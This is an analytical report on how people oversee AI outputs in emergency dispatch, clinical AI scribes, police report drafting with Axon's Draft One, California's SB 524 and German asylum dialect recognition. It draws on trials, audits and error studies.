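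The dispatchers had a written procedure for alerts, but Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have provided more education. Again, no group received more training than another. The nearest evidence is a Danish study in Juul Grabmayr and colleagues' review, in which recognition rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers learned to follow their existing question protocol strictly on every call. This is a much larger change than the alerts produced, but the study only compared results before and after the training, so other changes at the centre could have contributed. The training also didn't cover how to respond to software.

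The alert gave no reasons, so the dispatcher had nothing to check. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen system as its example of a tool without explanations. If the alert had included a reason such as "caller described gasping", she could have asked about the gasping, though reading the reason during such a call might also have slowed her down.

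Another possible explanation is that the alert often matched what dispatchers were already beginning to suspect. The software analysed the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, so a dispatcher who started to ask urgently about breathing may herself have raised the probability above the threshold.

The software also performed poorly on calls that are hard for people. Among the arrests it missed, the caller had described a different condition in 31% of cases and normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that dispatchers have trouble with the same things, especially the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, which callers often mistake for breathing. In a retrospective Swedish test on 851 arrests, another model recognised 52 that dispatchers had missed, and dispatchers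 recognised 38 that the model had missed, so combining the two could help, but only in a minority of cases.

The trial did not randomise calls for which the software raised no alert, which left out about 15% of the confirmed arrests. In ordinary use, dispatchers might come to rely on the alert and be less vigilant when none appears, which is one of the two forms of automation bias. They had less reason to do so during the trial because the system suppressed half of its alerts, so a blank screen was weaker evidence that there was no arrest.

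The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. If the alerts taught them to listen for certain phrases, they would have done better on the calls without alerts too, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not rule it out.

### Later trials in emergency dispatch

There has been very little follow-up. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases up to 8 August 2026 for studies published since 2021. They found 18, but only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and a Swedish one from March 2026. They rated the Copenhagen trial as having "some concerns" for bias. One weakness is that its researchers registered it only in August 2019, about eleven months after they began to enrol calls.

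*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which covered situations where at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. It predicted risk from the patient's details, the answers a nurse had recorded during the call and the nurse's typed notes, and did not analyse speech. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses and decided which patient would get the ambulance.

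Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to be in the worst condition, judged by a standard score for vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They also counted ties as correct. They analysed 1,245 situations at two dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024.

| Who chose the patient | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
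| Dispatchers without the software | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| The software, if dispatchers had always followed it (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers in this experiment did act on the output. Those who saw the recommendation chose the recommended patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who did not see it.

Dispatchers also overruled the software in about one case in five, and they would have done better on this measure if they had followed it. The gap between 68.3% and 72.2% comes entirely from those cases, which implies that the software's choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's when the two disagreed. Spangler and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, and a dispatcher may have had good reasons that a score based on vital signs doesn't capture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human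 override makes a system safer.

The software also marked its recommendations red for high confidence and orange for low. In the group that saw the marks, high-confidence recommendations were right 78.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4%, so the colours were informative. Dispatchers followed both kinds at almost the same rate, 81.7% and 80.3%. Several of the voluntary guidelines recommend that systems report their uncertainty, but in this case doing so made no measurable difference to what people did.

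The main result is fragile. Its P value was .047, just under the usual limit of .05, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed they used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. They stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers who got no recommendation also seem to have sometimes run the comparison again to try to get one, which may explain why the group with recommendations was larger (660 against 585). Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

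Taken at face value, though, it shows that the Copenhagen result does not hold for dispatchers in general. The two tasks differed in ways that may matter. In Sweden, the dispatcher asked for advice when she had to choose, and following it required no additional ambulance. In Copenhagen, an alert interrupted a dispatcher who was already talking to a frightened caller, and heeding it meant sending a doctor on what was usually a false alarm. No trial has compared these two kinds of advice. Spangler and colleagues also looked for signs that dispatchers had learned from the software and improved on cases they handled without it, and found none over nearly four years.

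For stroke, researchers have so far tested software on recordings of old calls. Medscape's *AI Improves Stroke Recognition in Emergency Calls* (2023) reports on another Copenhagen model, which transcribed about 344,000 calls from 2021 and identified 63% of the strokes, compared with 52.7% for the people who had taken the calls. Its positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% against 17.1%. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* repeats this comparison. The model would find more strokes while raising fewer false alarms, which the cardiac-arrest software could not do. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a Norwegian model, also retrospectively.

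The cardiac-arrest software is a reason for caution about these results. It found 84.1% of arrests in old recordings and 85.0% in live calls. The retrospective study therefore gave a good estimate of the software's accuracy, but it could not show what dispatchers would do with the alerts.

A larger study is planned in Canada, where several emergency call centres will alternate between periods with and without AI support, according to The Ottawa Hospital. The screen will show how likely a cardiac arrest is and why, for example because the caller said that someone was "making strange sounds". The researchers will measure survival as well as recognition. Based on early testing, they expect survival to improve by about five per cent.

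If the Canadian software helps, it will be hard to tell whether the explanations were the reason, because the study as described has no periods in which call-takers see alerts without explanations. Differences between centres in training or in the number of false alerts could also affect the result.

### How a wrong transcript changes what a listener hears

Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has shown that a listener who has already read a transcript may hear its words in the recording even if those words are wrong. A reviewer may therefore miss errors in a transcript, although it should be one of the easier outputs to review because she can play the recording.

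Her work concerns indistinct recordings in criminal cases, such as those from hidden microphones, for which police often supply a transcript to help the jury. In one experiment, she and two colleagues used an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. A detective believed that the caller had muttered a confession during a few unclear seconds. The researchers played the recording to volunteers before and after suggesting the disputed words. The volunteers tended not to hear a confession on their own, but many heard one after the suggestion, and the impression tended to persist.

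Psychologists call this priming. Listeners always use expectations to make sense of speech, and this normally helps them, for example when they follow a friend's conversation in a noisy bar. But a primed listener does not realise she has guessed. She seems to hear the words in the recording, so she may honestly report that she has checked the transcript against the audio.

Fraser's experiments used real speech, but the suggested words came from people rather than AI, and the recordings were much worse than a typical consultation or customer-service call. Clear speech leaves less room for suggestion. However, speech recognition errors often occur where a recording is hard to hear, and the software fills those parts with fluent, plausible words. If a caller says "he's not breathing right" over a bad line and the transcript reads "he's breathing all right", a reviewer who reads along while listening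 could well miss the error.

As a precaution, the reviewer can write down what she hears in an important passage before she sees the transcript, or a colleague who knows nothing about the case can listen to the passage. Both take longer than reading along, so they are realistic only for short passages on which something serious depends.

### Medical students who revised their notes

Talwalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, tried something close to the first precaution. In a May 2025 examination, 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school interviewed and examined actors playing patients. Each student then wrote a clinical note without the AI scribe's draft, and the scribe, made by Abridge, produced another note from a recording of the same encounter.

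Of the 104 students, 47 volunteered for the next step. After submitting their own notes, they received the AI note and revised their own, taking whatever they thought useful from it. Senior students scored both versions on ten elements, such as medications and the plan of care, without knowing which was which.

The revision changed little. Most of the original notes were already good, with median scores across the class of at least 81 out of 100 on every element. Only the "chief complaint", the line that states why the patient has come, changed noticeably, and it got worse. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes included in the chief complaint. Some students apparently copied the AI's shorter wording and lost the duration they had originally recorded.

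In a survey afterwards, 26 of the 47 participants agreed that the AI note had left out important details, though 31 thought it would be helpful as a first draft.

The decline in the chief complaint is weak evidence of automation bias. Its P value was .05, and the researchers tested ten elements without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and the AI note had no effect, the chance of at least one reaching that level would still be about 40%. No comparison group revised its notes without the AI version, so some of the change could come from revising a finished note.

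The weaker students may have benefited. Of the 12 with the lowest original scores, 9 improved, while 8 of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. Talwalkar and colleagues caution that this pattern could arise by chance, since people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.

The study's most important feature is probably that the students had to form their own view before they saw the AI note. The researchers think this may be why the note did so little harm. Doctors who use an ambient scribe normally start from its draft instead. The experiment can't show whether the order made the difference, because no group began with the AI note. It also doesn't measure how well the students detect errors, because the researchers didn't plant mistakes in the AI notes or score those notes separately.

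### Overseers of discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer can in principle find the mistakes in a transcript or clinical note by checking that one document. Discrimination is harder to see because it may show up only across many decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discrimination anyway. Recruiters who receive scores from recorded interviews face much the same task as the participants did, although the experiment did not use speech.

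The 1,400 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Some received hiring or lending recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others received them from one programmed to be fair.

The participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. An employer would have made decisions fairer by choosing the fair system than by relying on human oversight.

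There are at least two possible explanations for this. The participants may not have noticed the discrimination, which is hard to detect when looking at one recommendation at a time, or they may have noticed it and not considered it their job to intervene. They gave priority to their company's interests, which lends some support to the second explanation. In interviews after the experiment, they also pointed to a need for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Group-level checks would help recruiters notice bias, but they would still need to know that their employer wants them to act on it.

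## Medical notes and police reports drafted from recorded speech

Doctors and police officers now sign documents that software has drafted from recordings of their conversations. The signature should mean that a person has checked the draft. Records from hospitals and police departments give a fair idea of how often the drafts contain errors, but a much poorer idea of how often the signer notices them.

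### Errors in one health system's notes

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at University of California, Davis Health tried an ambient scribe in ordinary clinics for two months. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scribe drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for four types of error and rated each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if left uncorrected.

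| Type of error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it scored 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark from the visit, wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (22% against 11%). The drafts rated most harmful included one with an invented instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and one that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed.

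Nineteen of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. The published paper counts only these errors as significant, so it describes 94.7% of drafts as free from significant errors, whereas the preprint's abstract said "over 80%". One draft wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone, but the error did not count because the physician rated it 3. Only 68% of drafts raised no concerns.

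If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained a serious error. The estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to assess.

The scribe's supplier also measured how much the physicians edited its notes, although technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 notes. In half of these, physicians changed 9% of the words or fewer. They left 143 of the 960 (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between physicians.

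A lack of edits is weak evidence that nobody read a note, since many drafts needed no correction. A physician can also rewrite half a note for style and miss a wrong dose. Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared the editing data with the error ratings, so it is unknown whether any of the 143 unedited notes contained a serious error. They suggest tracking edits over time, because a rising share of unedited notes could mean physicians are becoming less careful.

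Researchers had documented hallucination in speech recognition before this pilot. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of audio clips. Long pauses made hallucinations more likely, which put people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, at a disadvantage. The tests used 2023 software, so they are weak evidence of current products' error rates. Ambient scribes also use a language model to turn the transcript into a note, and that model can add or drop facts even when the transcript is perfect.

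### Why omissions may be harder to catch

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read aloud scripts based on 11 real appointments while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

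Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to find because the clinician has to recall what is missing, whereas an addition only has to be recognised. Suppose a patient mentions recent weight loss at the end of an appointment. If the draft says "reports weight gain", the doctor sees a sentence that conflicts with her memory. If the draft doesn't mention weight, she has to remember the remark unprompted while reading a fluent note.

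Omissions are harder to notice after a delay. The UC Davis physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, when they may have already seen several other patients. The 18% figure for omissions is therefore probably too low, since physicians could report an omission only if they remembered what had been left out.

Biro and colleagues did not test the recall explanation, and there is some evidence against it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing drafts with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. That result may not apply to a doctor who signs notes from memory hours later, but it is a reason to treat the explanation as plausible rather than established.

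The difference is much clearer for software that checks notes. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and tested eight designs in which language models scored both notes against the transcript. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models achieved 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the correct note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact.

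Rewording the question did not make the checkers usable. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones.

Before opening the draft, a doctor could use the method by listing the few facts that the note must include. The Yale medical students did a fuller version of this when they wrote their own notes first.

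### Comparisons with notes written by people

The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians, using notes that each produced from recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The widest gap that Federal Practitioner reports was for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

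The clinicians wrote these notes outside a normal clinic, without the next patient waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. In a smaller comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters scored 18 pairs of notes, each with an AI note and a clinician's note from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy, while the AI notes were more thorough and better organised.

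Both comparisons used versions of the same type of note-quality questionnaire, whose ratings can be unreliable. In an earlier study of 220 emergency-department notes, two sets of ratings on one version, the PDQI-9, had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A difference of two or three points on such a scale means little, although a difference of more than 20 is harder to dismiss.

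The more important limitation for human oversight is that the VHA raters scored unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the edited note that enters the patient's chart. The comparison can't show whether a busy doctor working from a draft produces a better record than one working alone, which is what a hospital needs to know.

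### How the counting method changes the error rate

Physicians had concerns about roughly a third of the drafts at UC Davis, while residents found errors in 70% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The products, the patients and the definition of an error all differed. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the definition alone can affect the error rate.

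Researchers ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 simulated or scripted consultations and collected 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different companies then reviewed each finding, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which affected 177 notes (31.3%).

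The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. Another group consisted of invented identities, including a patient whose name was inaudible and whom the scribe called "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In ten remote consultations, scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened. One clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note described the rash anyway.

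The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and might have prevented some wrong dates. Even excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes had a verified error.

Fox and colleagues then gave one of the same models 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, with a more lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The model accepted 79.0% of the possible errors, in 96.5% of the notes, whereas under the strict instruction it had accepted 9.3%, in 27.8% of the notes.

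Neither rate is the true one. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 findings from the strict review, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also judged all 13 errors they saw that the strict review had rejected to be genuine. The strict review may have discarded many real mistakes, or the clinicians may have tended to accept anything presented to them as an error. These small samples cannot show which explanation is right.

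The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They do not name the scribes, so nobody can check the results for a particular product, but they released their prompts and findings to let others repeat the method.

Their results suggest where a clinician with little time should look:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- any examination the note describes
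- the patient's name and sex, if these did not come from an existing record
- the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud
- tests or prescriptions that the note records as done when someone had only proposed them

A doctor who remembers that the appointment was by telephone should be able to spot an invented examination immediately. Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors actually do so, and they call this an obvious next study.

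### NHS England's guidance, step by step

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* reached its third version on 29 July 2026. Its companion on information governance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, covers much of the daily work. A hospital following both would go through roughly these steps.

1. Choose a product. The hospital assesses the supplier, the product's safety and its handling of data. Fox and colleagues note that it must also obtain the supplier's rate of errors, omissions and other malfunctions. Their own results show why it should ask how the supplier counted them.

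2. Prepare the organisation. Managers settle the legal basis for using patients' data, who controls the data and how long anyone keeps it. They also make sure, through policies, training and audits where needed, that staff know they must check every output.

3. Tell the patient. The clinician explains the scribe at the start of the session. She doesn't need explicit consent for ordinary care, but if the patient objects she writes the note herself.

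4. Check the draft. The clinician does this every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the other language may need to check it too.

5. Correct and sign. She corrects mistakes before the note enters the record, and she is accountable for its accuracy. NHS England considers it good practice to state that a scribe helped to write it.

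6. Delete the recording. Once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, the hospital may delete the audio and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool.

7. Keep monitoring. The hospital audits its clinical documentation on a continuing basis. Patients can ask for copies of whatever it still holds, and a request pauses deletion. They can also ask for corrections.

A hospital still needs to do its own checks in the first step when a public body has approved a scribe. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, reviewed tests on two simulated conversations and found that scribes the provincial government had recommended regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information.

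Who learns about an error after sign-off depends partly on whether the scribe is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that it does not regulate products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, but suppliers of these drafting tools have no such duty under the device rules. The MHRA will therefore learn about the tools' mistakes mainly if clinicians report them through their hospitals, or if hospitals' contracts require suppliers to report them.

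The MHRA's position depends on the clinician's review. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) reports that the agency also advises users to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment. Doctors and patient advocates objected that this position relies on doctors to judge products they are not trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. The Royal College of Physicians pointed out that suppliers previously had to register with the MHRA as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to appear on the NHS's list of scribe suppliers.

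Losing that requirement may matter less than it seems to, because manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance. The more serious objection is that the exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors, and none of the large studies of scribes has measured whether they do. Australia's regulator instead exempts scribes that only transcribe and regulates those that generate a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state.

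### How much time is left for checking

Hospitals adopt AI scribes largely to save time, but the savings are small. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study at several sites in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports an estimated saving of about one minute per visit at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system.

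If a doctor sees 24 patients in an eight-hour day, saving 13.4 minutes that day amounts to about 34 seconds per patient. Spending an extra half-minute on each draft would use up nearly all of the time saved, and replaying a single 20-minute consultation would take longer than the whole day's saving.

These figures include the time clinicians spent checking drafts, so a doctor who skims her drafts will appear to save more time than one who reads them. A hospital that rewards time savings without measuring errors could encourage worse review. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a study in Catalan primary care, did measure how long professionals spent reviewing drafts, but it had no documentation times for the comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the professionals had saved time.

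The emergency-department review also cites research in which scribes reduced work exhaustion, and a randomised trial in which two products improved clinicians' well-being. A hospital could reasonably decide to pay for these benefits even if careful checking takes up all the time saved.

The case is weaker for police reports. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined these tools in 2025, it found only one randomised trial, which detected no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports (*SB 524*, 2025). The committee suggests this is likely because officers still have to review and edit the drafts.

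### How Draft One produces a police report

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes reports from their recordings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, examined it in 2025 using public records, user manuals and marketing material. According to EFF and the California committee, the officer's work goes as follows:

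1. The body camera records the incident. Draft One uses only the sound, so officers are supposed to describe aloud what they see. If nobody mentions a knife on the table, the draft will not either.
2. The officer selects the recording and the type of incident, such as a traffic violation.
3. A variant of ChatGPT writes the narrative and puts placeholders in brackets where the officer should add details.
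4. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders and corrects mistakes.
5. The officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report, and that they have reviewed it and made the edits needed to match their own recollection.
6. The officer submits the text to Axon's records system or pastes it into another one. When they close the window, the draft disappears.

In the fifth step, officers compare the draft with their memory, not with the recording. An officer who reads the draft before writing anything down may then remember the incident partly as the draft describes it, much as a transcript can change what a listener hears.

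An Oklahoma City detective has claimed that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard". The committee disagrees because a language model infers as well as transcribes. It cites a healthcare worker's testimony that an AI medical scribe described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. This is a single anecdote, but a similar inference in a police report could influence whether a prosecutor charges someone.

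### The missing drafts

EFF found that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor any later version. A reader of the final report could not tell which sentences came from the software and which from the officer, or whether the officer had changed anything.

Draft One kept logs, but they recorded very little. A supervisor could see that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. EFF found no function that listed every officer who had used the product or every report drafted with it, so a full audit could mean opening hundreds of individual logs.

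A department's own rules affected whether it could find its Draft One reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure sentence in every report, and it found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. Axon had better information than some of its customers. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a records request, Axon exported a list of their Draft One reports from its internal data.

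At a roundtable, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that Draft One doesn't keep drafts by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing it.

EFF replied that a word-processor file has one author, whereas with Draft One a company's software generates the text and an officer then edits it. EFF has the better argument, because an unedited AI draft is the best available evidence of how the AI performed and what the officer corrected, while sentences an officer wrote and abandoned reveal little about the word processor.

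EFF also describes the product as deliberately designed to avoid audits. Axon confirmed that it chose not to keep the drafts and wanted to spare its customers disclosure work, which is close to, but not quite the same as, designing the product to avoid audits. EFF is not a neutral observer, since it thinks police should not use AI to write reports at all, but Axon's manager confirmed its main factual claim.

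The signature did not always work as a safeguard. Axon told the Frederick police that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass features meant to stop them from submitting reports unread. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance.

### California's SB 524

California responded with a law about the record itself. As the bill stood in July 2025, it required police agencies to have a policy with the following elements:

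- Disclosure. Every page of an AI-assisted report names each AI program used and carries a sentence stating that AI wrote the report fully or in part.
- Signed verification. The officer signs to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- Retained draft. The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- Audit trail. The program records at least who used it and which video and audio it drew on.

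The bill also provided that no draft counts as the officer's official statement. This partly answers Axon's worry about disclosure. Without this provision, a defence lawyer could present every correction as evidence that the officer had changed their story, which would give officers a reason to leave drafts uncorrected.

The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, while organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it. Its author argued that existing products already had features such as disclosure and audit trails. The requirement to retain the draft was harder to meet, and EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

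Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California police departments could then lawfully use Draft One only if Axon began keeping their first drafts, which it did not do in the version EFF had examined.

The requirements leave some gaps. If an officer generates a draft, dislikes it and generates another, the duty to keep the "first draft" doesn't clearly cover the second, which may be the one the officer edited. The minimum audit trail does not show how long the officer spent on the review or whether they replayed the recording. Even if the police keep a draft, a defendant's lawyer would still have to obtain it.

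### What an outsider can verify

The table compares what a patient, defence lawyer or inspector could establish later if they had access to everything the organisation kept.

| Question | NHS note, after deletion of the recording | Draft One report as EFF found it | Report under SB 524 (July 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people say? | No record | Body-camera recording, while the agency keeps it | The same, and the audit trail identifies the recording |
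| What did the AI write? | Unknown, unless someone kept the draft | Unknown | First draft |
| What did the professional change? | Unknown, unless someone kept the draft | Unknown | Differences between the first draft and the final report |
| Who took responsibility? | The clinician | The officer | The officer |
| Did AI help to write it? | Clear if the clinician followed good practice and labelled it | Clear if the department requires a disclosure; otherwise in the logs | Stated on every page |
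| Did the person check it properly? | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect evidence only |

EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. Suppose the report states that he agreed he had been in the house. His lawyer can use the body-camera recording to argue that he agreed to nothing. But with the system EFF examined, she can't find out whether the officer misrepresented him or the software misinterpreted him and the officer missed the error. The saved draft that SB 524 requires would show which happened, and the same mistake in other drafts would suggest a fault in the software.

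A patient in the same position may have less evidence. If she told her doctor that she had stopped taking a drug and the note reads "continues medication", the recording would settle the matter. But the hospital may already have deleted it, because NHS England's guidance allows deletion as soon as the doctor has signed the note to confirm that it is accurate.

An auditor needs the recording, the draft and the final document to measure how well people review drafts. Suppose she compares the drafts and final versions of 100 police reports with their recordings, and finds that the drafts contained 60 errors, of which officers corrected 45, or 75%. With only the recordings and final reports, she would find the 15 remaining errors but wouldn't know whether the officers had corrected 45 others or none. With only the final reports, she might not find any errors.

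Even the full set doesn't show whether anyone read a draft that needed no changes. Logs of how long the draft was open and whether the officer replayed the audio would help, although an officer could leave a draft open without reading it. A department could also insert a few errors into drafts and count how many of them officers correct, as long as it removed the rest before anyone relied on the reports.

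Keeping every recording and draft is a particular problem in medicine, because stored consultations are a serious privacy risk and patients may speak less freely if they know the audio will be kept for years. But a hospital could use NHS England's exception for monitoring to keep the audio and unedited drafts for a small random sample of consultations, compare them with the signed notes within a few weeks, and then delete the audio and drafts. Its contract with the supplier should give it access to the drafts, since at UC Davis the editing data came from the supplier and covered only about one note in eight.

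## Asylum, benefits and hiring: cases where a voice analysis informed a decision

Staff can review a drafted note more easily than a software judgement about the speaker, such as where an asylum seeker comes from or whether a benefit claimant is telling the truth. Records from Germany and Britain, and a complaint from the United States, suggest that these judgements can affect people even when staff make the final decision.

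### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a program called DIAS since 2017 to estimate which dialect an asylum seeker speaks. It introduced the program after the large arrivals of 2015 and 2016, and after a German far-right extremist had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. According to Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, DIAS has been standard since 2018 for applicants who have no valid passport or equivalent, or whose documents staff can't immediately verify. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that BAMF uses it only on people over 14. The procedure is as follows:

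1. A BAMF employee dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in his native language for two to three minutes.
2. The software analyses his pronunciation, how often he uses each speech sound and how he builds sentences. It compares these with statistical models of the dialects it covers.
3. It reports a percentage for each dialect, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
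4. Staff use the report to prepare questions for the asylum hearing. If it contradicts what the applicant has said about his origin, they must tell him and let him respond.
5. If doubts remain after the hearing, outside linguists may analyse a new and longer recording, but only in very exceptional cases.

DIAS currently covers five groups of Arabic dialects, Dari and Farsi. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023.

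Manzotti quotes guidance from the EU's asylum agency that language analysis indicates where someone has lived and mixed with other people, not their nationality. A Syrian who grew up in Kuwait might well speak like a Kuwaiti, so a result of 85% Gulf Arabic does not mean an 85% chance that the applicant is a citizen of a Gulf state. The German government accepts part of this, and has stated that the results "can neither confirm nor refute" an applicant's account of his origin. BAMF maintains that DIAS only supports its staff, who consider several sources before they decide.

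The official recognition rate for Arabic dialects was 80% in 2017 and 87% in 2023, as Manzotti reports, and the rate for the other languages was 75% in 2022. By June 2026 BAMF was describing the rate as "up to 85%", according to Verfassungsblog. This is only a maximum, so applicants can't tell from it how often the software recognises their own dialect.

Even if the software recognises Levantine Arabic 87% of the time, many of its contradictions would be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 applicants claim to be Syrian, 50 of them falsely, and that all the honest ones speak Levantine Arabic. The software would assign the wrong dialect to about 124 of the 950 honest applicants. If it also contradicted all 50 false claims, about seven in ten of the 174 applicants it contradicted would be honest. A higher share of false claims would make the contradictions more reliable, but nobody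 knows the real share.

The software may also be less accurate for the applicants BAMF uses it on than for people whose dialect is easy to identify. BAMF has little need for software when the dialect is obvious. Verfassungsblog points out that applicants from border regions may not speak one identifiable dialect, and that others may use minority dialects. The language categories are also in doubt. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* quotes Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplies most of the training data. He said the idea of drawing bright lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", although he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages.

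Staff are not well prepared to notice these problems. Verfassungsblog found in June 2026, partly through a freedom-of-information request, that BAMF does not specifically train its staff about automation bias or selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. It also does not properly train them in how DIAS works and where it is weak. BAMF could not state precisely how much weight the report carries in a decision.

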